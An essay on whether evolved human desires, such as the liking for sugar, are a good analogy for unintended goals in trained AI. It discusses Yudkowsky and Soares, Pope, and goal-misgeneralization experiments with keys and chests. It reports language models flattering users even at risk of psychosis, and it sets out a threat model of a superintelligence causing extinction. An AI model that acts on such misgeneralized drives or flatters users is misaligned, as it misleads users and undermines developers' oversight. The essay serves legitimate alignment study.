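Most readers could reasonably discount the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because starvation, though as bad as ever, has become far less likely for them. A person also doesn't have to conclude that sex must be good for her because it is fun. It is fun because it helped her ancestors leave more descendants, and she may not share that aim.

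An agent following this advice has to count each feeling only once. Suppose the forager correctly works out from the strength of her appetite that her chance of success without food is 1/3. If she then also acts on her appetite, she will always eat, and her chance of success will drop to 0.500. If she follows her appetite without drawing any conclusion from it, her chance is 0.525. If she draws the conclusion and then eats only when her preference for eating is greater than 1/3, the part of it that comes from the liking, her chance is 0.556.

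All these figures measure survival. Someone who values enjoyment for its own sake still has a reason to eat food she likes after learning how she came to like it.

### Evolution as a warning about AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the gap between human desires and reproduction as a warning about AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, paraphrases them as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how selection or training shaped it. For instance, someone who knew only how humans evolved could hardly have foreseen that they would like ice cream and sucralose, or enjoy sex while using contraception.

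The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains evolved desires much as the economists do. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could plan for it, so selection gave them a compulsion to hoard nuts. Humans got their taste for sugar in a similar way. Once people were cleverer and had more technology, satisfying such desires no longer led as reliably to reproduction.

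Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that each improve its score. They think it tends to produce whatever most easily improves behaviour immediately, including drives that nobody intended. In one of their examples, training often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter, even when a user is at risk of psychosis. They predict that a superintelligent AI would pursue something equally unintended and cause human extinction as a side effect.

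The economists' models support part of this, since a creature in them can keep a built-in liking after it understands the world well enough to do without it, and the liking can then do more harm than before. But they attribute such likings to the difficulty of inheriting knowledge, whereas language models learn a great deal from text before developers reward them for anything. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a reply to the book, points out that no genome contains the concept of genetic fitness, while a language model can define it and can also list what people would want from a better dog. It concedes that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too.

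*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about whether AI will suddenly become far more capable, but it also rejects the comparison in which our ancestors were "trained" on the savannah and then "deployed" in a world with ice cream. Pope argues that each person's brain learns throughout life, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments. Evolution also changes the genome slightly once a generation, while a brain that updates itself only twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in 20 years. Evolution never intervenes when a brain learns something that lowers fitness.

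Pope is right that the comparison treats primary rewards and learned values as the same thing. A taste for sweetness is a primary reward, and it has stayed much the same while the world changed. In machine learning, developers set the primary reward and can change it whenever they like. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a network comes to pursue as a result of its training, which is closer to a learned value. The history of human appetites is good evidence that a fixed reward can become outdated, but weaker evidence about how learned values carry over to new situations.

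Pope goes further and says that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that by this standard we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases. The objection seems fair, since a comparison can be informative even when the mechanisms differ.

The reply about selective breeding proposes dogs as a better comparison. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the traits to reward, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The reply cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* to support the view that trained systems learn behaviour suited to the situations they met in training and do not seek reward at all costs. It adds that the comparison is not entirely reassuring, because superintelligent dogs might replace their owners with more devoted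 ones.

The two sides also disagree about why AI models flatter users. Yudkowsky and Soares compare flattery to the squirrel's compulsion, while the reply blames developers for rewarding models that users enjoy. Developers could test this by training a model further without rewarding flattery. If the flattery quickly disappeared, the reward was the main problem, but if it persisted, it would look more like a drive.

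### Too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case of a learned goal that persisted after it stopped being useful. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest it reaches. It is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

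Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. The researchers suggest the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did. They also cite Singh and colleagues' work on rewards for limited learners, and compare the agent's pursuit of keys with the human desire for food.

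The comparison with food is loose, because nobody rewarded the agent for picking up keys. It learned to pursue them as a means to opening chests, much as people learn to want money. It also had no chance to learn in the new mazes. With more training there, it would probably have stopped collecting spare keys, which brought no reward, whereas a person can eat sweets for decades and still like sugar.

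Such an agent's goal can also be hard to identify. In another of the games, a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end during training. The agent learned to run right, and it ignored the coin when the coin was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing next to the wall.

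Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rarer exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible score, the agent can end up with either goal. A faint liking survives natural selection for much the same reason, since it rarely harms the organism that has it.

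Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible one. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret in the levels where this mistake lowers its score, so it meets those levels more often. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the mistake, assuming that designers can train the agent in such levels and that the reward is correct there.

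The researchers tested the method on their own version of keys and chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless about 10% of the training mazes were like the test mazes. The most flexible regret-based method worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 was like them, as long as a separate program calculated the best possible score for each maze.

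When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its past results gave little indication of how much better it could have done. The method therefore had little basis for finding the mistakes it was meant to correct.

If no training level reveals the mistake, choosing among those levels can't help. Natural selection had the same problem with ice cream. In a discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, another of Pope's essays, a reader summarised his answer by saying that evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. To penalise it in advance, they need training situations that bring it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their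 most flexible method could prevent the mistake even when the original levels contained no such situations, but only if its random edits to those levels could create them.
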